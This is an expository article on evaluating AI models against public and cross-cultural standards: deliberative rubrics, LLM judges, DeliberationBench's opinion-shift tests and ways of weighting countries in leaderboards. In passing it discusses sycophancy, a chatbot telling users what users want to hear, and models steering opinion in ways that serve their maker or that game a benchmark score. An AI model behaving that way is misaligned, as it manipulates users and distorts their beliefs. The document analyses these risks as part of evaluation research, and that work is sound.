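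By default, two open models, Qwen3-30B and gpt-oss-120b, judge every plain-language criterion on the five-step scale in the example. Weval combines their ratings and uses Claude 3.5 Haiku if neither gives a valid one. Authors can choose other judges and weight individual criteria or whole prompts. They can also script a conversation in which the model being tested writes several replies, and the criteria then apply to all the replies together.

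An author can also list alternative sets of criteria, such as one for answering directly and another for asking a clarifying question. The response gets credit for whichever set it meets best. The documentation gives two incompatible ways to combine that credit with the score on the required criteria. In its worked example, a response averages 0.75 on three required criteria and 0.10 on its best alternative set, and the final score is the average of the two, 0.425. Another passage treats the alternative set as one more item alongside the required criteria, which would give 0.59. The detailed formula matches the worked example, so an alternative set seems to count as much as all the required criteria together. The documentation warns authors that careless use of alternatives can roughly halve a score.

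The guide to Weval's software describes a scheduled program that looks for new or outdated test files, runs them and saves the results, so readers can see whether a model's performance changes after an update. The platform then builds three leaderboards, one for safety and integrity, one for "global fluency", and one for helpfulness and reasoning. Weval's home page, *A Platform to Build and Share AI Evaluations*, describes the calculation only as combining and averaging results from several evaluations. If this is a simple average, a test with five prompts counts as much as a test with a hundred. In a March 2026 version of the page, the top five safety scores were 87%, 86%, 83%, 81% and 79%.

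A test on Weval can be built without any public judgements. For one on Sri Lanka, the local organisation Factum supplied the prompts, but Google's Gemini Deep Research assembled the rubrics. For another, the Collective Intelligence Project used Gemini 2.5 Pro to break human-written reference answers into criteria. These tests can still be useful. The Project reports that when it worked with Factum on questions about Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections, most models gave generic and irrelevant answers, often even when the prompt included local context. But readers need to check who wrote the rubric to know whose standards a score reflects.

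### A shared definition of political bias

The Project's most ambitious attempt to write criteria by deliberation concerned political bias in the United States. It reasoned that experts could not define bias in a way all sides would accept, so it brought together about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives, who identified shared principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The process produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria, with "over 70% consensus across political groups" on what counts as bias.

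The Project's review doesn't explain how it calculated the 70%. If at least 70% of each group endorsed the criteria, the agreement is impressive. But an average of 70% across three groups of equal size could mean that 95% of liberals, 85% of moderates and only 30% of conservatives endorsed them. The review also leaves out how participants deliberated, how their statements became criteria and how any model scored.

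Other evidence makes agreement across parties plausible. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports on 10,007 Americans who compared anonymous responses from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. They rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. A short instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, particularly among Republicans. However, people who agree on which way a response leans may still disagree on 107 detailed criteria for a fair one.

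Developers have also written their own tests for political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a framework that bases its measures of bias on observed model behaviour, starting with American English. Anthropic has released an automated test of political even-handedness for other developers to use. Such tests are easier to repeat than a deliberation, but the company being tested decides what counts as bias. The Project's version lets the public decide, but only Americans, whose idea of a balanced answer may not suit politics in India or Brazil.

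For 2026, the Project planned to extend the approach to evaluating whether models are truthful and impartial, and whether they reason in good faith. Experts would set the technical requirements, and the rest would come from public deliberation.

### OpenAI's survey and the CoVal rubrics

According to OpenAI, each participant in its 2025 survey reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree about the ideal response. About a third of the participants lived in the United States. All participants had to be able to read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language.

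OpenAI generated the prompts from sections of its Model Spec, without participants' input. Each prompt came with four responses, three written to reflect different views and one from GPT-4o. Participants ranked them and explained why. They then rated six pre-written criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add and rate their own.

OpenAI first used the rankings to check, and in places revise, the Model Spec. A reasoning model ranked the same responses using the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already been trained on human preferences, so the 80% agreement may partly reflect that training.

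OpenAI tried using both a researcher and an automated process to find changes worth making. In one conversation, the researcher saw that people would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated process missed this. OpenAI did not ask participants whether its final proposals matched what they meant.

CoVal, the dataset that Hitzig and colleagues built from the ratings, contains 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. It comes in two versions. The full version keeps every usable criterion, an average of 15.4 per prompt, even where they conflict. A response earns points for each criterion it meets:

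points = average rating × (number of raters)^¼

The researchers add up the points and divide by the highest achievable total. Because of the fourth root, each extra rater adds less weight than the one before. A ready-made criterion that 16 people rated at +5 on average is worth 5 × 2 = 10 points, since the fourth root of 16 is 2. Participants never saw each other's suggestions, so each added criterion was rated only by the person who wrote it. If that person rated it at +10, it is also worth 10 points. A single enthusiastic participant can therefore count as much as 16 moderate ones. This keeps unusual views in the score, but it is very different from bridging agreement.

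Like a national average, an average rating can hide disagreement. If half the raters give a criterion +10 and half give it −6, its average is +2, the same as for a criterion that everyone mildly likes.

The core version keeps up to four criteria per prompt. A language model, with human review, merges similar criteria and selects the highest-rated ones that don't conflict. A response's score is the share of these criteria it meets. Hitzig and colleagues say this version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

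For the prompt about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, the core rubric leaves out two criteria from the full rubric: that the model should give relevant Islamic context, and that it should avoid religious commentary unless the user wants it. The core rubric also has no direct equivalent of "Point out patriarchal power dynamics and potential drawbacks for women". Under the closest core criterion, the model only has to mention how polygyny affects gender equality.

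Vague values can also become very specific checks. One parent asks for help talking to a child "about our beliefs on being gay". The core rubric requires at least three conversation starters and a short script. GPT-5's chat version failed this criterion because it gave only one example of what to say and offered to draft a script. It also didn't encourage the parent to express unconditional love. It scored 50%, while the reasoning version scored 100%. Half of that gap comes from the criterion about conversation starters and a script, which is largely a preference about format.

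Two other criteria in the same rubric are hard to reconcile. One requires a neutral tone without personal opinions, while the other requires the model to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. A parent with traditional beliefs is unlikely to consider that affirmation neutral.

Despite these problems, the scores predict what people prefer. Hitzig and colleagues tested this with 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before. For 140 prompts, participants ranked the crowd's earlier favourite response, a version rewritten to meet more criteria, and a version rewritten only to be more helpful and clear in general. The last version is a control, because people might prefer any polished text.

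When two responses had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores agreed with the group's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs with the full rubric and 76% with the core rubric. Agreement was lower on the original responses, at 61% and 58%, but the two sets of responses differed too much to compare directly. Large score differences predicted preferences much better than small ones, so a narrow lead on such a test is weak evidence of what people prefer.

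The two versions ordered about 90% of pairs the same way, so on these responses the core rubric predicted preferences almost as well as the full rubric. But the core rubric may still have left out minority views, because a rubric can predict the crowd's overall ranking well while omitting everything a small group asked for.

### Samiksha: questions from Indian users

Samiksha also lets people outside the AI companies shape the questions. The Collective Intelligence Project runs it with Microsoft Research India and Karya, an organisation that offers paid digital work to people with few other opportunities. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot on health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam.

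The team first interviewed five civil-society organisations about what people in their communities ask chatbots and what could go wrong. It turned their answers into instructions for 15 paid workers, who wrote questions from their own experience. Three models answered the questions, and the workers and LLM judges scored the responses for clarity and fluency, helpfulness and relevance, completeness and conciseness, and accuracy.

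Scorers use the same four qualities for every question, so scores are easier to compare than in CoVal, which has a separate rubric for each prompt. But much depends on how each scorer interprets words such as "helpful". Local scorers can judge whether advice is understandable and practical for people around them, but they may not notice a wrong dose. The organisation SimPPL dealt with this in a separate Weval test on maternal health in India by having 20 medical professionals review the questions.

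The 15 workers were native speakers and regular chatbot users aged 19 to 36, and 14 had at least an undergraduate education. Their questions probably reflect Indian life better than translated exam questions do, but this small group can't represent the people the civil-society organisations serve.

The full programme was much larger than the pilot, with more than 25,000 queries in 11 languages and over 100,000 manual evaluations across healthcare, agriculture, education and law, according to the Collective Intelligence Project. If three models answered each query, as in the pilot, there would be about 1.3 human evaluations per answer. That is enough to compare the models' average performance, but individual answers would rarely be evaluated more than once. The Project's review includes no scores for any model.

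Other researchers followed the same collection process for *UPDESH* (2025), a project on training data for Indian languages. The paper reports 91,982 head-to-head comparisons between model versions, using 4,399 queries in 11 languages on health, education, finance and law.

### Minority views lost in summaries

Organisers with thousands of statements often ask a language model to summarise them before anyone writes criteria. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests how much is lost in this step, using a dataset called DeliberationBank. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions. Five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people then each wrote their own opinion and rated a summary on how well it represented that opinion and how informative, neutral and suitable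 for policymaking it was.

The researchers trained an automatic judge on these ratings and used it to compare 18 models as summarisers. In another test, 1,000 Americans gave their views on tariffs or on how AI will change life, and said whether they thought their view was a minority one. The project page for *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* reports that every model's summaries represented the self-described minority views less well than other views.

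Some of this gap is unavoidable, since a short summary can't give a view held by three people as much space as one held by 200. People may also be wrong about whether their view is rare. But criteria based on such a summary will leave out any views it omitted, and a later check for bridging agreement can't recover them because it only covers the statements that remain.

A possible remedy is to show participants the draft and let them object. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained a system that drafts a group statement from people's opinions, collects their critiques and revises the draft. In a study with 5,734 participants, people preferred its statements to those written by humans. According to the Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of civic technology, the final statements still represented minority views. However,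 the system is designed to find common ground, while a rubric may also need to record where people disagree.

Publishing the raw statements is an easier safeguard. Because the full version of CoVal is public, anyone can see the request for Islamic context, put it back and score the models again.

### How reliable LLM judges are

DeliberationBank also tested LLM judges directly, by giving them the same opinions, summaries and instructions as the human raters. The correlation between the models' ratings and the people's was below 0.4 on each of the four qualities. Larger models did better than very small ones.

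The judges may be somewhat better than this suggests. Only one person rated each item, and whether a summary represents someone's view is partly a personal judgment. Two people with similar opinions might have rated the same item differently, so even an ideal judge could not reach a correlation of 1.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* reports that judges have hidden biases that persist despite common ways of improving prompts. The Project recommends using different models as judges, testing them against human decisions and stress-testing the scoring categories. Weval follows the first recommendation by using two different models as its default judges. A second judge helps when errors are random, but not when both models make the same mistake. Bang and colleagues found that strong models often make the same mistakes when predicting survey results, and judges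 may too.

Hamna and colleagues found that LLM judges in the Samiksha pilot gave very consistent scores within a narrow range, while human scores varied more and were more sensitive to nuances of language, missing information and subtle factual differences. Suppose people give three models average scores of 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 out of 5, and an LLM judge gives them 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2. The order is the same, but the judge's scores make a poor model look nearly as good as the best one, and a small error could reverse the ranking. Consistent scoring therefore doesn't guarantee that an LLM judge detects what native speakers notice. The benchmark covers only Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, so it doesn't show how much worse the judges perform in these languages than in English.

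The clearest evidence supports training a judge on human ratings. The judge built from DeliberationBank is a small language model trained on 3,600 of the 4,500 sets of ratings. On the other 900, its ratings had an overall correlation of about 0.48 with people's, compared with about 0.20 for the next best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also took about 0.03 seconds per item, while most of the other models took more than 8.

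With a correlation of 0.48, the judge still gets many individual verdicts wrong, but its averages are more reliable. Its ranking of the five models that wrote the summaries had a correlation of 0.70 with the human ranking, although five models are too few for a precise estimate. The training ratings all came from Americans, so a judge for Kannada would need its own ratings.

Organisers who can't afford to train a judge can at least measure how often the one they use agrees with people in each language. If native speakers check 200 random verdicts and agree with 80% of them, the true rate is probably between about 74% and 86%. For 11 languages this would take 2,200 checks, roughly 2% of the manual evaluations that Samiksha has collected.

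## Using changes of opinion after deliberation as a standard

A criteria test covers only the chatbot's reply, but a conversation can also change what the user thinks. Someone who talks to a chatbot about romantic relationships between people and chatbots may become more or less accepting of them, and a rubric score won't show that change. DeliberationBench, by Hewitt and colleagues, tests this influence, using the changes of opinion in deliberative polls as its standard.

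### Why a process can serve as a standard

*AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* (Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt) rejects the option of building a model that never changes anyone's mind. A user who learns an accurate fact about a policy may have good reason to change position, and a model rewarded for keeping opinions fixed might withhold that fact. Developers therefore need a way to tell good influence from bad.

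People disagree about which way a chatbot should move opinion, so the direction of its influence can't be the standard for judging it. A supporter of a wealth tax might welcome a chatbot that makes the tax more popular, while an opponent would call it propaganda. But both might agree that it is fair for people to change their minds after reading a balanced briefing, talking to people who disagree and questioning experts on each side. If they accept that process, they have a reason to accept the resulting changes of opinion as a standard, even when those changes go against their own views. The benchmark's creators conclude that a model's influence on a user should resemble the influence a deliberative poll would have had.

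They also argue that deliberation informs people and respects their autonomy, since participants change their minds mainly for reasons they recognise as good. *Beyond Polarization* offers some evidence from a 2021 event with 617 participants from American colleges and universities. The researchers used language models to code 6,232 statements from the small-group discussions. Groups whose members spoke more favourably about a proposal moved further towards it, especially when speakers supported their points with examples or anecdotes, but new ideas made no detectable difference.

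The link also held for people who said nothing about the proposal. Reasons seem to matter, but some participants may simply have gone along with the group, and an observational study can't separate these two explanations.

### The experiment

DeliberationBench uses 65 proposals in 12 topics from four American polls:

| Poll | US participants | Subjects | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| America in One Room, 2019 | 523 | Taxes and benefits | 9 |
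| America in One Room, 2021 | 962 | Climate and energy | 12 |
| America in One Room, 2022 | 582 | Voting rules | 8 |
| Meta Community Forum, 2023 | 393 | Chatbots | 36 |

Hewitt and colleagues left out subjects such as immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the polls. One of the chatbot proposals is close to the running example of emotional bonds. The proposal is that users should be free to use chatbots as they like, including for romantic relationships, if they are told how the chatbot was designed.

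The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific and randomly assigned each of them a topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Participants rated the topic's proposals from 0 to 10, chatted with the model and rated the proposals again. About three-quarters discussed their topic, while the rest, a control group, talked about travel.

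In the discussion group, the models' only hidden instruction was not to reveal their name or company. A suggested opening message asked the chatbot to act as a discussion partner. The experiment therefore measured how much models influence people without being told to persuade them. Conversations lasted 10 minutes on average, while the Meta forum lasted a weekend.

About 44% of the discussion group said the chatbot had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals, counting moves in either direction. Some of this movement is ordinary inconsistency, because people often give slightly different ratings when asked twice.

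### Whether opinions moved in the same direction

For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after the conversations with the average change in the original poll. In the Meta forum, for example, Americans' average rating of chatbots using past conversations without the user's knowledge fell by 0.97 points. A model would match the poll on this proposal if its users' average rating also fell.

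Across the proposals, the two sets of changes were positively associated, with p = 0.02 for the political questions and p = 0.01 for the chatbot questions. A p-value is the probability of finding an association at least this strong if none existed. These values are good evidence of a link, but they don't measure how closely the changes matched. The association also held within groups defined by party or by initial opinion.

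The control group showed no significant association (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26). This suggests that discussing the topic caused the match, and that chatting with an AI or reconsidering the questions alone would not have. However, the control group was about a third the size of the discussion group, so its averages were noisier and any association was harder to detect. A direct test of whether the association differed between the two groups would be more convincing than two separate results.

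The standard is noisy too. Chang and colleagues compared American participants in the Meta forum with the forum's control group. The two groups' opinions changed by significantly different amounts on only three of the 35 proposals that are in both this analysis and DeliberationBench, and chance would produce about two. Deliberation may have had real effects that were too small to detect with this sample. But on romantic relationships with chatbots, American participants' average rating rose by just 0.15 points, so the poll gives little guidance on which way a model should move people. Such noise also weakens the measured association, so the true match between models and polls could be closer than the experiment found.

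### Why the spread of opinion differed

People disagreed more after talking to a model, with the standard deviation of their ratings rising by 0.11 points on the political questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions. In the original polls, it had fallen by 0.13. The rise after the conversations was statistically significant, but the difference from the control group was not (p = 0.07), so the experiment doesn't establish that discussing the topics caused it.

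The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican fell by 0.31 points in the polls (p = 0.02) but barely changed after the conversations (+0.03, p = 0.71). The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it deserves somewhat less weight than their main result.

Some of the narrowing in the polls may not be caused by deliberation. According to *Beyond Polarization*, the variance of opinion (the square of the standard deviation) fell by a median of 9.3% among participants across the Meta forum's four countries. It also fell by 5.8% among controls, who answered the survey twice but did not deliberate. In an earlier Meta forum covering 32 countries, variance fell less among participants than among controls, and it rose on 28 of 71 questions. A wider spread of opinion therefore doesn't necessarily indicate bad influence.

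The same study also measures how much the order of people's opinions changes, using Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else, and about 0 if the order after deliberation is unrelated to the order before. In the 2023 forum, the median tau was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for controls, so deliberation changed the order more than re-asking the questions did. DeliberationBench's main comparison uses average changes, so a model that moved everyone by half a point could match a poll in which some people moved several points and others moved the opposite way. Adding tau to the benchmark would distinguish these cases.

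Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain why the conversations did not bring the parties closer. A chatbot may tell users what they want to hear, while a political opponent in a small group usually won't. The researchers did not test this explanation.

Other experiments suggest that a conversation's effect on polarisation depends on how it is set up. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), short chatbot conversations reduced hostility between parties when the chatbot defied expectations, either by siding with the user's party but disagreeing with the user, or by siding with the other party but agreeing with the user. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) reports that argumentative dialogues in line with a person's existing attitude reduced polarisation more than dialogues that went against it. A model may therefore reduce polarisation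 less when it is only asked to be a discussion partner than it could in another format.

### Why the benchmark is a poor basis for a ranking

The six models influenced people in very similar ways. In separate tests on each of the 12 topics, the models' effects differed significantly only on American emissions targets (p = 0.01), and this difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. With 12 tests, there is about an 11% chance that at least one would reach p = 0.01 even if the models had identical effects.

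The samples may have been too small to detect some real differences. About 43 people discussed each topic with each model. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two models' average effects on a proposal has a margin of error of about 0.85 points. Only one of the average American shifts in the Meta forum was larger than that. Reducing the margin to 0.2 points would require about 770 people for each combination of model and topic, or roughly 55,000 in all.

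Participants' ratings of the conversations cannot replace measurements of how their opinions changed. Participants found DeepSeek accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 significantly lower than the other models on most measures, but the two models had similar effects on opinion.

Kroner Dale and colleagues find the similarity between models encouraging. It suggests that none of the six was pushing Americans in an unusual direction, but it wouldn't reveal a bias that all six share. The researchers propose including results in model cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. A model card suits the benchmark better than a leaderboard because it can report a warning sign without ranking models on differences too small to measure.

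### Why a higher score is not always better

A model could move people's opinions in the same direction as a poll by giving faulty or one-sided arguments. The match could also arise because models and briefing materials both reflect published expert opinion. Kroner Dale and colleagues therefore want developers to use the benchmark alongside tests of whether a model leaves people with accurate beliefs and represents different viewpoints fairly.

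A model could also do better than the poll. If new evidence about nuclear power has appeared since 2021, an accurate chatbot might move people in the opposite direction from the poll and lose points for it. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences case by case, particularly when a model's influence benefits the company that made it. One example would be a chatbot that made users more comfortable with companies using their past conversations without telling them.

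Another poll might not have produced the same changes. Experts choose what goes into the briefing materials, and the findings on small groups suggest that opinion follows what participants happen to say. Averaging over many groups reduces the effect of any one discussion, but the benchmark still depends on the assumption that a different random sample would have shifted in roughly the same way. Repeating a poll with a new sample would test this.

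For these reasons, the benchmark's creators do not want developers to train models to raise the score. They treat a zero or negative association as concerning, but don't claim that a perfect association would be ideal. Training on the score would also undermine the argument for using deliberation as a standard. A developer could reward a model for using any argument that moved users towards the positions Americans favoured after a poll. The model would score well, but its users would not have gone through anything like the deliberation that made those changes acceptable.

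### Simulated users

Testing every new model on thousands of people is expensive. Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to simulate users with AI and run a human experiment only when the simulation gives an unusual result. First, they intend to check the simulation against data from real experiments.

Recent evidence suggests this will be difficult. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) had five models answer questions as participants in the 2019 America in One Room poll, before and after reading balanced briefings. On questions about the opposing party, real participants became slightly less hostile, by 0.21 points, while those simulated by GPT-5.1 became more hostile, by 0.50 points. Participants simulated by three other models became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as real participants, and those simulated by DeepSeek V3 hardly changed.

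When the researchers replaced the briefings with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, the simulated hostility fell by 0.75 points with both models they tested. This was more than three times the change among people who had deliberated, so we can't treat such shifts as responses to the arguments. GPT-5.1 did better on policy questions, which are closer to those in DeliberationBench, but its answers still moved in the wrong direction on 12 of 47. The comparison puts the models at some disadvantage, because the real participants also talked to each other and questioned experts.

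If a simulation misses a harmful influence, nobody will run the human experiment that could have revealed it. Testing a few randomly chosen models on people, whatever the simulation predicts, would help catch such failures. Simulating the polls themselves looks no easier, since *Can LLMs deliberate?* reports that language models' views move further apart when they deliberate in groups, whereas people's views tend to converge.

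### What a multi-country version would need

All of DeliberationBench's data come from Americans. The Meta forum also had 1,152 participants in Brazil, Germany and Spain, but the benchmark uses only its 393 participants in the United States. The table shows why researchers can't apply the American results elsewhere. Each figure is the change in participants' average rating on the 0–10 scale minus the change among controls, and asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

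| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should use past conversations, even if the user is not informed | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
| Informed users should be able to use chatbots as they like, including for romantic relationships | −0.35 | +0.60* | −0.08 | +0.11 |
| People should be able to use chatbots to help their relationships without the other person knowing | −0.73* | +0.45* | +0.27 | −0.27 |
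| Chatbots should draw on international organisations' perspectives, even if these conflict with local ones | −0.55* | −0.09 | +0.49* | −0.25 |

A model that made people more favourable to international organisations' perspectives would match the shift in the Spanish poll but go against the shift in the Brazilian one. In the report by Chang and colleagues, participants in all four countries moved in the same direction on only 13 of the 36 proposals. That count doesn't subtract the changes in the control groups, and many of the shifts were small enough to be noise. A multi-country benchmark would therefore need a separate standard for each country.

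The designers would also have to decide whether to subtract the control group's change in opinion from the participants' change. In Germany, support for secretly using chatbots in relationships fell by 0.12 points among participants and by 0.57 points among controls. Deliberation therefore appears to lower support by 0.12 points without the subtraction and to raise it by 0.45 points with it, so the choice determines which models match the German poll.

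Each country would then need its own experiment, with people talking to the models in their own language. The chatbot topics make up half of the American experiment, so repeating that half at the same scale would take about 2,000 people per country, or 6,000 for Brazil, Germany and Spain together.

Covering more countries would require other polls. The five-country forum that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held with Meta in October 2024 was about AI agents, so its results can't simply be added to the 2023 data. Its national samples were also smaller. Among the 393 Americans in the 2023 forum, the smallest statistically significant average shift was about 0.3 points. With 177 people, the average per country in 2024, the shift would have to be about 0.45 points. The 32-country forum had 6,342 participants and a control group of similar size, but its questions were about safety and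 governance in virtual worlds.

Researchers would also need to check whether people in each country accept deliberative polling as a fair way to change opinions. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method is rooted in Western liberal democracy and that communitarian or Confucian traditions may judge influence differently. If people in a country reject the process, the main argument for the benchmark does not apply there, even if the polling data are good.

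## Combining many groups' judgements into one ranking

If every country has its own standard, a model gets a separate score for each country. To publish a single ranking, organisers have to combine these scores, and which model ranks first can depend on the rule they use.

| Model | Large country (1,400 million people) | Medium country (80 million) | Small country (6 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
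| Y | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

### Weighting countries

Here are the combined scores under four possible rules:

| Rule | Weights (large, medium, small) | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every country counts equally | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Countries count by population | 94.2%, 5.4%, 0.4% | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Countries count by the square root of population | 76.7%, 18.3%, 5.0% | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Only the worst-served country counts | The lowest score for each model | 0.60 | 0.62 |

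X ranks first only when every country counts equally. This rule treats countries as the units that deserve a say, so a large country can't outvote all the others. But it also gives each person in the small country 233 times as much weight as each person in the large one.

Weighting by population counts every person equally. In this example, the large country then almost entirely determines the ranking, and X would lose even with a perfect score of 1.00 in both other countries.

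With square-root weights, a person in the small country counts about 15 times as much as a person in the large one. Lionel Penrose proposed this rule in 1946 for international bodies in which each country casts a single block vote. If people's opinions are independent, the rule gives citizens of every country equal voting power. A leaderboard averages scores instead of counting block votes, so Penrose's argument doesn't apply, and the square root is just a compromise between weighting countries equally and weighting people equally.

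The last rule scores a model by how well it serves the country it serves worst, so improvements elsewhere don't raise its score. It is also very sensitive to measurement error. If a model's true score is 0.70 in each of 60 countries and every measurement has a standard error of 0.05, the lowest measured score will be about 0.58 on average. The country with the lowest score may have had an unlucky sample, and when sample sizes differ, it will often be one of the countries with the smallest samples.

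Researchers who study language technology have put the first three rules into one formula. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (2021) introduced a family of scores that runs from equal weight for every language to weight by number of speakers. *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022), which applies it to Indian languages, gives the weights. Applied to countries, they are:

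*w*ᵢ = *n*ᵢ^τ / Σ *n*ⱼ^τ

Here *n*ᵢ is the population of country *i*. The weights are equal when τ is 0, proportional to population when τ is 1, and proportional to the square root of population when τ is ½. In the example, X leads when τ is below about 0.32 and Y leads when it is above. The study of Indian languages used τ = 1 to measure the benefit to all speakers.

*GlobalBench* (2023), a benchmark of language technology, reports both an equal-weighted and a population-weighted score, along with a measure of how evenly the technology serves different languages. Organisers of public-opinion leaderboards could easily do the same, so that readers can see whether a model's lead depends on the weights.

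Survey researchers face the same choice whenever they combine countries. The European Social Survey interviews similar numbers of people in countries of very different sizes, and CESSDA's *Weights of survey data* describes a population size weight that corrects for this. Carey's *Countries and Citizens* advises using such a weight for a combined average but not for comparing countries. This weight is separate from the weights that correct each country's own sample.

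### Ranking models from pairwise votes

Many leaderboards have no scores to average, only votes. On LMArena, a public website now called Arena, a user types a request, sees replies from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site then fits a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each language model *a* a score θ and assumes:

P(*a* beats *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θₐ − θ_b)))

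Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a model that leads by 1 has a 73% chance. The site picks the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, giving more weight to votes on pairs it rarely shows.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula ignores who is voting. It treats every vote as if it came from the same average person, so each model has a single quality score for everybody. If *a* beats *b* 60% of the time and *b* beats *c* 60% of the time, the formula implies that *a* beats *c* 69% of the time, a prediction that can be checked against the votes. The actual figure may differ if the population is split into camps with opposite tastes.

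The method also gives countries weights that nobody chose. It counts every vote, so a country's influence depends on how many of its people visit the site and how often they vote. A country of 80 million with few visitors can easily have less influence than the country of 6 million.

### Protecting large minorities

Haghtalab and colleagues illustrate the problem with six models, *a* to *f*. Suppose 60% of users rank them in that order and 40% rank them in exactly the reverse order. In every pairing, 60% of users prefer the model that comes earlier in the alphabet, so Bradley–Terry ranks the models from *a* to *f*. The top three models in this ranking are the three that the other 40% of users like least.

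They also construct a second population that has the same percentages for every pair, but where everyone's favourite is *a*, *b* or *c*. The top three serve that population well. Bradley–Terry can't distinguish the two populations because it doesn't account for which votes came from the same person.

To distinguish them, the researchers use local stability, a condition from the theory of electing committees. A set of *k* models is locally stable if, for every model outside the set, at most 1/*k* of users prefer that model to everything in the set. The condition is meant to let any group of more than a third of users claim one of three places. In the first population, 40% of users prefer *f* to all of *a*, *b* and *c*, so the top three fail the condition. The top four and top five also fail, because their limits are 25% and 20%.

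Putting *f* second, after *a*, would fix all of this, since everyone's favourite would then be in the top two. But *f* would rank above *b*, even though 60% of users prefer *b* and think *f* is the worst of the six. A locally stable ranking is therefore better understood as a list of models to try, in which every large camp soon finds one it likes, than as an order from best to worst. Bridging agreement would instead favour a model that both camps find acceptable.

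The researchers' algorithm fills *k* places in rounds:

1. It finds a lottery over small sets of models that represents the current users fairly well, then picks one set from that lottery.
2. It counts a user as satisfied if they like their favourite model in the chosen set at least as much as their favourite in a randomly drawn set, in at least about a quarter of draws.
3. It sets the satisfied users aside and repeats the process for the rest, with about half as many places to fill.

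Each round cuts the share of unsatisfied users to about a quarter of its previous level or less but only halves the number of places, so the remaining users get more places relative to their number. To build a ranking, the method selects sets of models of size 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and lists the new models from each set in turn.

With high probability, the share of users who prefer some outside model to the whole selected set is at most slightly more than 16/*k*. For rankings built by doubling, the bound is four times as large, about 64/*k*. This would be 640% for a top ten, and a bound above 100% rules nothing out, so the proof is useful only for leaderboards with more than 64 models. Support for using the method on ordinary leaderboards therefore has to come from experiments.

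Haghtalab and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated voters because it has to choose which models each user compares next, which is impossible with LMArena's existing votes. For each of the 20 largest categories of request on LMArena, they took a typical ranking of 20 leading models and simulated users whose rankings varied around it. When users in a category mostly agreed, the Bradley–Terry top four and top five both broke the limit. With moderate variation, only the top five did. With a lot of variation, none of the Bradley–Terry sets did, because there were no longer any large groups of users with similar rankings. Their doubling method and a simpler one that adds one model at a time stayed within the limit at every list length and level of variation.

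Bradley–Terry failed only at a few lengths, and the camps were categories of request, such as coding, rather than countries. The simulation also gave each user one fixed ranking, although real people may prefer one model for writing code and another for writing letters.

Local stability alone would not be enough for small countries. In the three-country example, the medium country has 5.4% of the people. Even if they all had the same favourite model, the limit would not guarantee them a place until the top 19. For the small country, the guarantee would start at the top 248. Counting countries equally would give each a third of the total weight and guarantee all three a place by the top four, so using local stability still requires choosing country weights.

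### HUMAINE: one table with group differences

Prolific, whose panel supplies participants for Global Dialogues, runs HUMAINE, a leaderboard that estimates how groups differ and combines their judgements into one ranking. Prolific's *Leaderboards* lists HUMAINE as covering 27 models, more than 20,000 participants and 22 demographic groups. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) analyses a slightly larger version with 28 models and 23,404 participants.

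All participants live in the United States or the United Kingdom. The groups are three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three American and five British political affiliations. When Prolific launched the leaderboard, *HUMAINE* (2025) announced plans to add more countries and languages.

Participants choose a topic and talk to two anonymous models at once, with every message going to both. After at least three turns, they pick a winner or declare a tie on reasoning, communication style, fluidity, trust and safety, and overall quality. The statistical model behind the ranking extends Bradley–Terry in two ways. First, a language model's score can rise or fall with the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. Second, it allows for ties:

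P(A wins) = e^η / *Z*, P(tie) = ν / *Z*, P(B wins) = e^(−η) / *Z*

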